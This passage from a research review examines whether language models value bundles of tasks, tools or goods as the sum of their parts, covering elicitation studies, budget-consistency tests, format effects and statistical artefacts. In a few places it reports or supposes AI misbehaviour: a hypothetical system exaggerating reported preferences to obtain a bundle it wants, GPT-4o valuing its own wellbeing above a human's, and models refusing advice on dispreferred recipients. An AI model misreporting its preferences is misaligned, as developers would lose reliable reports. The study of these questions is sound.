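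Schedules chosen with the proxy's help were worth 19.3 per cent more on average than those based on the scores alone. In the same simulation, having the simulated student answer 20 comparisons raised the value by 14.2 per cent. The proxy made many mistakes and the simulated student made none, but the proxy answered about fifteen times as many questions. The proxy's help made the schedule worse in 26 of 100 runs.

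The proxy, a small version of Llama 3.1, answered 72 per cent of the comparisons correctly when prompted to list the courses in each schedule and consider complements and substitutes before choosing. Without these steps, its accuracy was 60 per cent and the improvement in the schedules was not statistically significant. The researchers also simulated proxies that made mistakes at random. One that was right 60 per cent of the time still raised the value by 4 per cent, but one that was right 55 per cent of the time lowered it by 14 per cent. In these simulations, a large number of answers made up for a 40 per cent error rate, but not for a 45 per cent one.

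These simulated students described what they wanted unusually well, because a language model wrote each description from a list of the student's true values, including complements and substitutes. A real student who leaves the adjustment fields empty might not mention those interactions in writing either. The simulation also had unlimited places in every course, so students never competed for them.

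Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested proxies in nine auctions, each with three simulated bidders and six items, such as tablets and headphones or different kinds of jam. The goal was to divide each auction's items so that their total value to the bidders was as high as possible.

Their baseline was an older learning method that uses value queries and demand queries. It assumes that a bundle is worth only as much as the most valuable bundle inside it whose value has been learned. In the four-item example, after learning that {c,d} is worth 10, the method would estimate {a,c,d} at 10 until it queried that bundle, although the true value is 15. Adding any item raises a bundle's value in that example, so the method would have to learn the values of all 15 bundles separately.

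| Proxy | Questions per bidder to reach 75% of the best total |
|---|---|
| Older learning method | about 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | about 10 |
| Language model also estimates the values of other bundles | 4 |
| Language model also asks an open question first | 2 |

A language model that only chose the questions did no better than the older method. The improvement came from letting the model estimate the values of bundles it hadn't asked about. These estimates were less useful for learning every value exactly, where a combination of the two methods needed about ten more questions than the older method alone.

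The results may overstate how well the proxies would work for human bidders, because GPT-4o-mini served as both the bidders and the proxies. A proxy could estimate a bidder's values partly because it would have given similar ones. Huang and colleagues found that a model from another company inferred broadly similar values from the same descriptions, so the estimates don't depend on one model. But a real person's values may be harder to predict from a short description.

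### What carries over to AI systems

The most useful lesson for measuring an AI system's own preferences is to ask about interactions directly. If a form asks for a score for each item but makes comments on combinations optional, a system may leave the comments blank even when some items interact. Unlike a student with ten minutes, it can answer a separate question about each of the 300 pairs. The course allocation results also suggest using some questions to compare the bundles with the highest estimates, since mistakes about those bundles are the most likely to affect the final choice.

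The figure of 84 per cent doesn't carry over to AI systems, because it depends on how strongly the courses interacted and which schedules the students compared. In the four-item example, adding up perfectly accurate single-item values correctly predicts only eight of the 15 comparisons between pairs. A set of tools that an AI system uses together could easily contain more interactions than a list of courses. The students also wanted schedules of about the same size, so the zero point mattered less than it would for an AI system choosing between one tool and three.

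We also can't assume that an AI system's choices between bundles are more reliable than its scores for single items. Budish and Kessler had good reason to assume this for students, but the course allocation proxy often made mistakes when it had to keep track of many courses. The proxy was a small model from 2024, and a newer model in a brief trial answered more than 80 per cent of the comparisons correctly. Both models were predicting a simulated student's choices, so the researchers could check the answers against a list of true values. We have no such list for an AI system's own preferences, so we can only check its reports against its other answers and its choices.

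## Do language models value bundles as the sum of their items?

We can test whether a language model values a bundle as the sum of its items by having it choose between single items, then between combinations of the same items, and comparing the results. Robert Gambee did this with tasks in *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* (2026). This is the most direct test so far, but it is a post on the forum LessWrong and covers only two small models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

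### Single tasks and sequences of two

Gambee used twelve tasks. Ten came from Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which lists the five tasks Claude Opus 4 preferred most and the five it preferred least. The favourites included writing a short philosophical poem and designing a cheap water filter. The least preferred were seriously harmful, such as engineering a lethal virus or planning to sabotage nuclear power plants. The last two tasks were "Do nothing", which served as an opt-out, and "Do anything you like".

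The models chose between tasks without carrying them out. Each option was a single task in one experiment and a sequence of two tasks in the other. Gambee used five wordings for each comparison and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the answers, with the opt-out set at zero. Gambee then added the ratings of the two tasks in each sequence and plotted the sums against the sequences' own ratings.

The correlation was clear but far from perfect, and Gambee concluded that task ratings add up to an extent. The errors followed a pattern. For GPT-5 mini, a straight line through the points underestimated the ratings of sequences of the most disliked tasks and overestimated those of sequences of more neutral tasks. For Haiku, the opt-out ranked below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks.

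The result for Haiku is more damaging to additivity. Under any additive valuation, if two tasks are each better than doing nothing, then doing both is also better than doing nothing. Haiku chose each task over doing nothing but chose doing nothing over the pair, and no change of scale can make those choices additive. Haiku may favor writing one poem but not doing two pieces of work. But it is unclear what "Do nothing" means as part of a sequence. If it ends the conversation, no second task can follow it, so the option may have meant different things in the two experiments.

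### Why a high correlation is weak evidence

In the four-item example, the correlation between the summed and true values of the six pairs is −0.16, because {c,d} has the lowest sum but the highest true value. If we add four tasks that the system dislikes, each worth −10 and not interacting with anything, the correlation across all 28 pairs is 0.99. But addition still ranks {c,d} last of the original six pairs.

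The correlation rises because the pairs' values now differ by much more than the size of any interaction. Two disliked tasks are worth −20, a disliked task with one of the original items is worth between −9 and −5, and two original items are worth between 5 and 10. Summing the items' values easily separates these three groups, and the correlation mostly reflects that separation. Gambee's tasks have the same structure, since they come from the two ends of Anthropic's ranking.

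The correlation can be high even if every pair interacts. Suppose there are five welcome tasks, worth 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, and five harmful ones, worth −4, −4.5, −5, −5.5 and −6. Each pair has an interaction of either +2 or −2, with equal probability. The expected correlation is about 0.96, yet using the sums to choose between two sequences of welcome tasks would pick the worse one about a quarter of the time.

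A model could produce a clear correlation without adding up the tasks' values. For example, it could judge each sequence only by its worst task, where five welcome tasks are worth 3 each and five harmful ones are worth −10 each.

| Sequence | Number of pairs | Sum of values | Value of the worst task | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two harmful tasks | 10 | −20 | −10 | −13.6 |
| One of each | 25 | −7 | −10 | −7.1 |
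| Two welcome tasks | 10 | 6 | 3 | −0.6 |

The correlation between the sums and the actual values is 0.80. The line is too low for sequences of two harmful tasks and too high for sequences of one harmful and one harmless task. These errors resemble those for GPT-5 mini. A model could plausibly work this way, because a request for a lethal virus is enough reason to reject a whole sequence, and a second harmful request makes little difference. But the resemblance is loose, because Gambee describes the overrated sequences as made up of tasks that the model felt more neutral about, and these may not be the mixed ones. Plotting the three kinds of sequence separately would help show whether they are.

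The ratings of harmful sequences also need particular caution. For single tasks, Gambee let the models answer in free text as well as in a fixed format, and in free text both models frequently refused to choose between disliked tasks. For sequences, the models could answer only in the fixed format, which forced them to pick one. A choice between two sequences of harmful tasks may therefore reveal very little about preference, although these sequences have the lowest sums and so strongly influence the correlation.

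The test also doesn't separate the effect of combining two tasks from the effect of their order. Twelve tasks form 66 pairs but 132 ordered pairs, and a model might rate "a poem, then a water filter" differently from the reverse. Averaging the ratings of the two orders would remove the order effect, and the difference between them would measure it.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that values add up, because any straight line with a positive slope gives one. Suppose a model values every sequence at 60 per cent of the sum, a fixed proportion like those in the experiments that *Bundling Complements* cites. The correlation is then 1, but the model prefers a single task worth 5 to a sequence of two tasks worth 4 each, which it values at 4.8. The slope in Gambee's plot can't show whether values add up either, because the two sets of ratings come from separate experiments. If a model chose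 less consistently between long options than between short ones, its ratings of sequences would be closer together even if its values added up. Putting single tasks and sequences on one list would avoid this problem.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test like this on a larger model. In the Center for AI Safety's work on AI wellbeing, Ren and colleagues used comparisons of bundles, but they may have found their zero point by assuming that a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, so the comparisons don't clearly test that assumption.

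Anyone who repeats the test should avoid telling the model to look for interactions, because it might invent some to complete the task. Soumalias and colleagues had a model list the complements and substitutes in each course schedule, but that model worked from a student's description rather than reporting its own preferences.

### Ten units of the same thing

A bundle can also consist of several units of one good. Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in a particular country, and fitted utilities to them from forced choices. They then fitted a curve for each good:

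U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(1) is 0, b is the utility of one unit, and a determines how quickly utility rises with quantity. The researchers report that this curve often fits very well.

Under this curve, every doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69a, so going from one unit to two adds as much as going from 50 to 100. Going from one unit to ten adds 2.30a, and so does going from ten to 100. If a bundle's value were the sum of its units' values, the second step would add ten times as much as the first, because it adds 90 units rather than nine.

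One unit has a utility of b and ten have b + 2.30a, so ten units are worth ten times as much as one only if the zero point of the utility scale happens to make b about 0.26a. Even with that zero point, twenty units would be worth only 12.7 times as much as one.

The units are substitutes for one another. For a system that already has one unit, the interaction between the next two is

U(3) − 2U(2) + U(1) = a ln(3/4),

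or about −0.29a. We can't do this calculation for a system that has none, because the logarithm falls without limit as N approaches zero. The curve therefore can't tell us what the first unit adds to nothing.

The logarithm could also come from the way utilities are fitted, because fitted utilities reflect how consistently a model picks one option over another. Suppose a model values every life equally, but its estimates of quantities are typically off by 20 per cent, whether the quantity is 10 or 10,000. It would then pick 20 lives over 10 exactly as often as 200 over 100. Its fitted utilities would follow a logarithmic curve even though it valued a group of lives at the sum of their individual values.

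We could distinguish the two explanations by offering a choice between saving 20 lives for certain and a lottery that saves either 10 or 30 with equal probability. A model that maximises expected utility should be indifferent if it values every life equally. If its utility is logarithmic, it should prefer the certain 20, because it would value the lottery the same as saving about 17 lives for certain.

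### From exchange rates to mixed bundles

Mazeika and colleagues used these curves to calculate exchange rates, or how much of one good a model treats as equal to a given amount of another. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. They also compared the wellbeing of different people and AI systems, measured in quality-adjusted life years, and found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that a model may deny preferring one country's population if asked directly.

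An exchange rate comes from setting two curves equal. If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same a, the rate is the same at every quantity, and a rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life means that b is 2.30a higher for Japan. If a differs, the rate changes with the quantity. Suppose a is 1 for the United States and 1.5 for Japan, and one Japanese life equals ten American ones. Ten Japanese lives would then equal about 316 American ones, rather than the 100 that a constant rate would give.

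Each outcome in these comparisons contains only one good, so the rates don't determine the value of a mixture. Suppose one life in Japan is worth ten in the United States at every quantity, and a bundle saves one life in Japan and ten in the United States. We could convert the Japanese life into ten American ones, which makes the bundle equal to 20 American lives. Or we could add the utilities of its two parts. If a is 1 and b is 0 for the United States, each part has a utility of 2.30, and the total of about 4.61 is the utility of 100 American lives.

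Both calculations use the same exchange rate and assume a form of additivity. The first adds lives after converting them, while the second adds utilities, so the second method's answer also depends on the zero point. If b were 1 for the United States instead of 0, the second method would give 272 American lives. To find out which method is right, if either is, we would have to ask the model to compare the mixed bundle with different numbers of American lives.

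The same problem arises in research on models that shop for people. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) mentions a study that estimated how much models would pay for individual features of a hotel room. A room is a bundle of features, and adding up their prices gives the right price for the room only if the features don't interact.

### Choosing amounts under a budget

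Economists often study combinations of goods by giving people a budget and prices, then recording how much of each good they buy. Chen and colleagues applied this method to GPT in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). According to Reusens and colleagues, such work found some evidence of economic rationality, but the results were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated these budget tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two accounts, which turned points into payoffs at different rates. Only one account paid out, and each was equally likely to be that account. In a second version, the model divided the points between itself and another participant. The researchers ran each version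 100 times with every model.

The researchers scored the choices for consistency. For example, a system might have 12 points to spend on computing time and storage, with prices that change between rounds.

| Round | Price of computing time | Price of storage | Units of each bought | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 and 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 and 2 | 9 |

In round 1, the system could have bought the other bundle and had 3 points left, so its choice implies that it prefers the bundle of 2 and 5 to the bundle of 5 and 2. Its choice in round 2 implies the opposite. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out contradictions like this one, including those that involve a chain of several choices.

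GARP matters because of a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. As stated in *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026), the theorem is that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. For every bundle, this function must rank some slightly different bundle higher, which rules out the trivial explanation that the system values all bundles equally.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how badly a system fails GARP. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that at a level of 0.95, we treat an affordable bundle as worse than the chosen one only if it cost less than 95 per cent as much, as if the buyer had thrown away 5 per cent of the budget. The index is the highest level at which no contradiction remains. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 9 out of 12 points, so the contradiction disappears at 0.75.

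These are the average scores that Wang, Yao and colleagues report, with the range of averages from comparable experiments on people.

| Chooser | Two accounts | Two participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| People | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

The models were about as consistent as people or more so, although Llama and Qwen scored lower when they had to make all 25 decisions in one answer. Human choices often fail to satisfy GARP exactly. Aguiar and Kashaev analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods, and only 20 people satisfied GARP across all their choices.

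A model can score 1 and still fail GARP. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that this can happen when one of the rejected bundles cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Ignoring even a tiny fraction of the budget then removes the contradiction.

### Why consistent choices need not be additive

A system can pass GARP whether or not it values a bundle as the sum of its items, because the theorem doesn't require the utility function to be additive. Suppose three systems face the prices in the example, again with 12 points to spend. The first values a bundle at the total number of units. The second needs one unit of storage for every unit of computing time, so it values a bundle at the smaller of the two amounts. The third values a bundle at the product of the two amounts.

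| Value of a bundle | Units bought in round 1 | Units bought in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the amounts | 12 and 0 | 0 and 12 |
| Smaller of the amounts | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Product of the amounts | 6 and 3 | 3 and 6 |

All three systems would satisfy GARP in any number of rounds and score 1. But the goods are perfect complements for the second system, so we can't describe its preferences by adding a value for computing time to a value for storage. If it has one unit of each, an extra unit of either good alone adds nothing, but an extra unit of each makes the bundle twice as good. If its values were additive, adding both would also add nothing.

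The third system would buy the same bundles at all prices as a system that added the logarithms of the two amounts. We therefore can't distinguish the two by their budget choices, and would need a lottery test such as Fishburn's.

Aguiar and Kashaev wanted to train a forecasting model on the purchases of many different rational buyers, so they generated artificial purchases at random and kept those that satisfied GARP. This let them draw on the very large range of utility functions that GARP allows without choosing a formula for any of them.

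The experiments by Wang, Yao and colleagues also show that consistency and preferences are different. Giving the models personas, such as an occupation, did not significantly affect their consistency scores, but in a separate set of economic games it significantly changed what the models chose.

The task with two accounts is also limited as a test of bundles because only one account pays out. The model never receives both payoffs, so they can't complement each other as the interpreter and the dataset do. The version with two participants is closer to a real bundle because both receive their payoffs. A model that favors equality might then value a payoff to the other participant more when its own payoff is large, which would make the payoffs complements. Such a model could pass GARP just as easily as one whose choices depend only on the total.

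To test additivity with budget choices, we would need to check whether any additive valuation explains the choices, which is stricter than GARP. As with Debreu's theorem, at least three goods would be better. *Revealed Rationality* proposes giving a model a role, an income and prices, and varying the setting from groceries to retirement savings to time spent on different tasks. The time setting would be the most relevant to a model's own preferences, if the model were dividing its own time and not playing a person.

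The goods also have to be clearly defined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes language models as rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, but notes that the classical theory assumes explicit budgets. Tests on language models may treat the prompt as something like a budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle. A consistent result on such a test would be weak evidence of whether a model values two tools or tasks together at the sum of their separate values.

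### Risk, return and a cheaper test

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measure how twelve models trade return against risk. A typical choice is between a portfolio with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and one with an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Every model was risk-averse, though some were much more so than others.

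The model picks a single portfolio, and return and risk are two properties of that portfolio, not goods that the model could have together or separately. The researchers also assumed a formula for the trade-off between return and risk, with a single number for risk aversion. The results therefore don't show whether the model values a bundle of goods as the sum of its items.

In their results, adding a clearly worse third portfolio could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, although the order mostly stayed the same. This still matters for bundles because adding up fitted values relies on the strength of preferences, not just their order.

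Buchanan and Foster's method could make a proper bundle test possible with far fewer model runs. When a model has to answer "A" or "B", it calculates an internal score for each letter, and the difference between the scores determines how likely it is to pick one over the other. Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly from open-weight models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. A researcher can then measure the strength of a preference from one run instead of many repeated answers, even when the model would give the same answer every time.

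For twenty tasks, a researcher could compare each task and each pair of tasks with "nothing", in both orders, which would take 420 runs. The score difference for a pair, minus the differences for its two tasks, would estimate the interaction between the tasks. This works only if a given score difference means the same for a pair as for a single task. Buchanan and Foster assume a constant scale across their own prompts, which all concern portfolios. Options of different lengths could easily break that assumption, so the researcher should first try the method on pairs in which the second task is trivial, such as writing a single full stop, and should barely change the score.

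## How do unreliable answers distort inferred bundle values?

We find an interaction by subtracting some measured values from others, so errors in those values can look like an interaction. The errors do less harm if they cancel out.

Suppose the measured value of each item has an independent error of typical size s. In a bundle of k items, these errors partly cancel, so the sum has a typical error of only s√k. But if every value is too high by the same amount b, the sum is too high by kb. The table shows both cases for errors of 0.5 per item.

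| Items in the bundle | Typical error of the sum, independent errors | Error of the sum, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 50 |

Asking each question four times as often halves the independent errors but leaves a shared bias unchanged. Like a misplaced zero point, the bias distorts only comparisons between bundles of different sizes.

Interactions are harder to measure than single values. The interaction of a pair combines four measurements (the pair, each item alone, and neither item), so independent errors of size s give it a typical error of 2s. If every measured value in the four-item example had an error of 1, the estimated interaction between the context window and the notes file would have an error of 2, as large as the interaction itself. Reducing the interaction's error to 0.5 would take sixteen times as many answers. A five-item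 interaction combines 32 measurements and has a typical error of about 5.7s.

Noise also produces false interactions. With twenty items, a researcher who tests all 190 pairs and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false positive on each should expect nine or ten false interactions if no items interact.

### Values that depend on the question

Some errors remain no matter how often we repeat a question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* tested this with six models, which estimated how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each model received a short description of what the person wanted and answered each of 300 questions 15 times.

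Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others showed two items with prices and asked how much one price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If a model values one hotel room at $300 and another at $200, its answer to the second kind of question should be $100 when the listed prices are equal.

The researchers gave each item the value that best fitted a model's answers. They divided the questions into nine groups, each with one type of item and one description of the person. For five models, no set of values could explain the average answers in any group. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set of values could explain them in four of the nine groups. The remaining error was typically 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotel rooms.

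Much of the disagreement was between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds differed detectably in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 12.5 per cent. Although the results don't show how consistently models would report their own preferences, they show why we shouldn't measure items with one kind of question and bundles with another. For example, the notes file and the interpreter don't interact, and together they are worth 7. If answers about the pair were 20 per cent too low, we would measure 5.6 and wrongly conclude that the two were substitutes.

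The researchers also tested adding up a model's answers. They took four changes, such as a shorter flight or a larger apartment, and divided each into smaller steps. With two steps, the sum of the answers differed from the direct answer by 0.5 to 8.3 per cent of the price on average, depending on the model. With sixteen steps, it differed by 10.5 to 36.2 per cent. For GPT-OSS 120B, the error grew by a factor of 4.4. If every step had an error of the same size, independent errors would produce a factor of 2.8 and a shared bias would produce a factor of 8. But smaller steps may have smaller errors, and four changes are too few to establish a general rule.

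### Five formats for the same preferences

When models report their own preferences, the format of the question can matter even more. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. Each model answered in five formats, five times each:

- a forced choice between two outcomes, with the wording that Mazeika and colleagues used;
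- a prediction of which outcome it would choose;
- an offer of points with a cost attached, which grew in numbered steps until the model stopped taking the points;
- the same kind of offer with the cost described in words;
- a direct request for an exchange rate between outcomes.

Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covers the other five. Hung found that 87.6 per cent of the variation between models in how they ordered the outcomes changed with the format. In 95 per cent of simulations with no format effect, this figure was below 36.5 per cent.

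The 87.6 per cent figure covers only differences between models, which made up about a fifth of all the variation in the scores, so it doesn't mean that the format determines 87.6 per cent of an answer. Another 18 per cent of the variation came from differences between outcomes that held across models and formats.

Answers correlated strongly between similar formats, at 0.99 for forced choices and predictions of those choices, and 0.86 for the two formats with points. But the correlations between forced choices and the formats with points were only 0.01 and −0.29. Hung cautions that the negative correlation could come from one scale being reversed by mistake. The formats may also measure different things, since how readily a model gives up points may depend on how much weight it gives the instruction to collect them.

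Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found much closer agreement between two formats. They had five models choose between pairs of potential donation recipients and also rank 36 of them in a single answer. The rankings from the two formats correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. But in both formats the model directly states which recipients it prefers, so the two are more alike than a forced choice and an offer of points.

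Hung also estimated how well a new set of formats and answers would reproduce a model's ordering of the outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Five formats with five answers each scored 0.35. Doubling the number of answers per format would raise this to 0.38, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.52. A score of 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Some outcomes scored much higher than the average, such as human oversight, which scored 0.89 with the original five formats.

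We would therefore repeat all the item and bundle questions in a second format. If a and b look like substitutes in one format and complements in the other, collecting more answers in either format won't show which is right.

### Several orderings in one model

Even with a single format, one set of values may not be enough to describe a model. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

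If a model has one ordering and the same amount of noise for every item, its choices should follow a rule called *strong stochastic transitivity*. For example, if it chooses x over y 60 per cent of the time and y over z 70 per cent of the time, it should choose x over z at least 70 per cent of the time. The researchers found larger violations of this rule than noise could explain in nearly all combinations of model and task. The violations persisted when they looked at one wording and one order at a time.

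Thurstone's model can also break this rule if each item has a different variance, so a violation alone doesn't prove that an AI model has several orderings. A cycle is stronger evidence, because a single ordering can produce one only by chance, whatever the variances. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

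The researchers then fitted a mixture model, which assumes that an AI model uses one of up to five orderings each time it answers. Each ordering has its own Bradley–Terry scores, and the mixture also allows for some random answers. The researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those pairs. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering did. The largest improvements were for half-lives and the car dilemmas.

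These orderings don't necessarily represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver 41st in its main ordering of US cities but third in two others, probably because of confusion about Denver's population. In human answers to the car dilemmas, by contrast, the largest ordering favored protecting children and pregnant women, while another favored protecting doctors and executives.

A mixture of orderings may not explain every inconsistency either. For Gemma 4 31B, the fit found only one ordering in the car dilemmas, but the model's choices there violated transitivity more than noise could explain. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from noise correlated between items.

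### How a mixture imitates an interaction

Chawla and colleagues didn't ask about bundles, but a mixture would cause problems for bundles too. Suppose a system has two modes and uses each half the time. Two items are each worth +4 in one mode and −2 in the other, on a log-odds scale where 0 means that the system chooses the option over nothing half the time.

The system chooses a single item over nothing 98 per cent of the time in the first mode and 12 per cent in the second, which averages to 55 per cent, or log-odds of 0.20. Both items together are worth +8 in the first mode and −4 in the second, so the system chooses the pair 51 per cent of the time overall, or log-odds of 0.04. Adding the log-odds for the two single items predicts 0.41 for the pair, so the items look like substitutes even though they don't interact in either mode.

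This happens because the system already chooses the single item close to 100 per cent of the time in the first mode. Adding the second item raises that rate by less than 2 percentage points, but lowers the rate in the second mode by 10 points.

If the items have positive value in different modes, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose one item is worth +4 in the first mode and −2 in the second, and the other is worth −2 in the first and +4 in the second. Together they are worth +2 in both modes.

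| Items | Value of the pair in each mode | Pair chosen over nothing | Log-odds of the pair | Sum of single-item log-odds | Apparent interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked in the same mode | +8 and −4 | 51% | 0.04 | 0.41 | −0.37 |
| Liked in different modes | +2 and +2 | 88% | 2.00 | 0.41 | +1.59 |

More answers would only make us more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 1,000 answers to each question, the apparent interaction of −0.37 would be more than three times its standard error.

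A mixture can even reverse a choice. If the system uses the first mode 48 per cent of the time instead of half, it chooses each item over nothing in 53 per cent of answers but chooses the pair over nothing in only 49 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar reversal between single tasks and sequences of two in Gambee's experiment. A mixture of two additive valuations can explain such choices, though a single one can't.

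### Do models act on the preferences they report?

Even a consistent report may not predict what a model does. Slama and colleagues compared five models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients with the models' behaviour in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice closely followed their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less.

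Their performance on other tasks depended much less on their preferences. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, though one of them improved only from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent. Another model was less accurate when it preferred the recipient, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no significant effect in any model, but they had too few trials to detect a small one.

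Whether the refusals show an interaction also depends on the scale. When a model disliked both recipients, it refused more times before answering than the sum of the two recipients' separate effects would predict. This can happen even when the effects add exactly on the log-odds scale. Suppose the odds of a refusal are 0.2 to 1 when the model likes both recipients, and each disliked recipient multiplies those odds by five. The average number of refusals before an answer is then 0.2 with no disliked recipients, 1 with one, and 5 with two. The first disliked recipient adds 0.8 refusals, so adding the separate effects predicts only 1.8 refusals with two.

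*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested effort more directly by comparing texts that models wrote for preferred and less preferred outcomes. The text for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that produced a winner (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit.

The judges, a panel of three language models, could detect differences in quality. When the researchers instead added an instruction to make a strong effort, the text won 76.8 per cent of the time. Text from a model told that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" won 61.2 per cent of the time. Promising money for a harmful cause reduced quality, and the text won only 40.5 per cent of the time against text written with no promised outcome. Prompts can therefore make models write better or worse, but promising outcomes the models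 preferred did not reliably improve their writing.

Preferences can also fail to predict choices when several goals conflict. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) measured the weight language models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Preferences measured with standard questions didn't consistently predict the models' choices in three games about cooperation and shared resources. But a model of preferences and decision-making fitted to one game predicted choices in the others with some success. This suggests that we would learn more by watching a system choose between bundles of tasks with conflicting goals than by asking it about each goal separately.

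A model's stable report of its preferences can matter even if the model doesn't try harder for what it prefers. A translator may prefer novels to contracts but translate both equally well. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may similarly encourage them to perform well whatever they prefer. A developer choosing tools for a system needs to know which tools it would pick, not whether it would work harder to get them. A user who receives biased donation advice has reason to care about the preference behind it, even if the model writes equally good essays for every cause.

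This reply doesn't help if the report is unstable. If a system reports preferring {a,b} in one format and {c,d} in another, a developer still doesn't know which pair to provide.

If its reports decide what a system receives, the system may also gain by misreporting. In the four-item example, suppose a developer gives the system the two items with the highest reported values. If the system reports honestly, it gets {a,b}, which it values at 7. If it exaggerates the values of c and d, it can get {c,d}, which it values at 10. Asking about pairs would remove this reason to exaggerate, but a system competing with others for computing time might still have another. The answers in the forced-choice studies above didn't decide what the models received, so those studies provide little evidence about how models would answer if their answers did.

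### Separating interactions from artefacts

A real interaction should have the same sign whichever option comes first and however we word the question, so we should estimate it separately for each order and wording before combining the results. If we pool the answers first, as Mazeika and colleagues did, we can create a false interaction in the same way as with two modes.

Pooling answers from both presentation orders can make independent items look like complements. Suppose that, in log-odds, two items are each worth 1 and are worth 2 together, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 2. The system chooses a single item over nothing 95 per cent of the time when the item comes first and 27 per cent when it comes second. Pooling gives 61 per cent, or log-odds of 0.45. For the pair, the figures are 98 and 50 per cent, which pool to 74 per cent, or log-odds of 1.05. Since 1.05 is more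 than twice 0.45, the pair appears to be worth more than the sum of its items. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders instead recovers the correct values of 1 and 2.

Position bias may depend on the options, so we can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested three older models on choices between job applicants and between colours for a child's room. The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. A correction that works for two attractive bundles could therefore worsen a comparison between two unattractive ones.

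Letting the answers vary also helps. When Yin and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer, the models chose colours by position at least 98 per cent of the time. With more random answers, a preference became visible in eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour quality. For bundles, we would likewise ask each question many times, with the options in both orders, at a setting that lets the answers vary.

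Bundles also take longer to describe than single items, and the length may affect a model's answers. We can avoid this by listing all four items in every option and marking each one "included" or "not included". The empty option is then as long as the full bundle. Mentioning the missing items could affect the answers too, so we should compare this format with an ordinary one. We can also test randomly chosen pairs of items. If nearly all appear to be substitutes to about the same degree, the cause is more likely the way we describe pairs than the items themselves.

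To check for several modes, we can ask about two items in the same conversation. The system with two equally common modes would choose both items over nothing in about 49 per cent of conversations if it stayed in one mode, compared with 30 per cent if its answers were independent. But a model may also repeat its first answer for consistency, so this test works best alongside a mixture fit.

For bundles, we would fit a mixture in which each ordering has its own item values and a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. We would then test whether this mixture or a single valuation with interactions between pairs of items better predicts the system's choices about bundles we left out of both fits. In simulated data, Chawla and colleagues' method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

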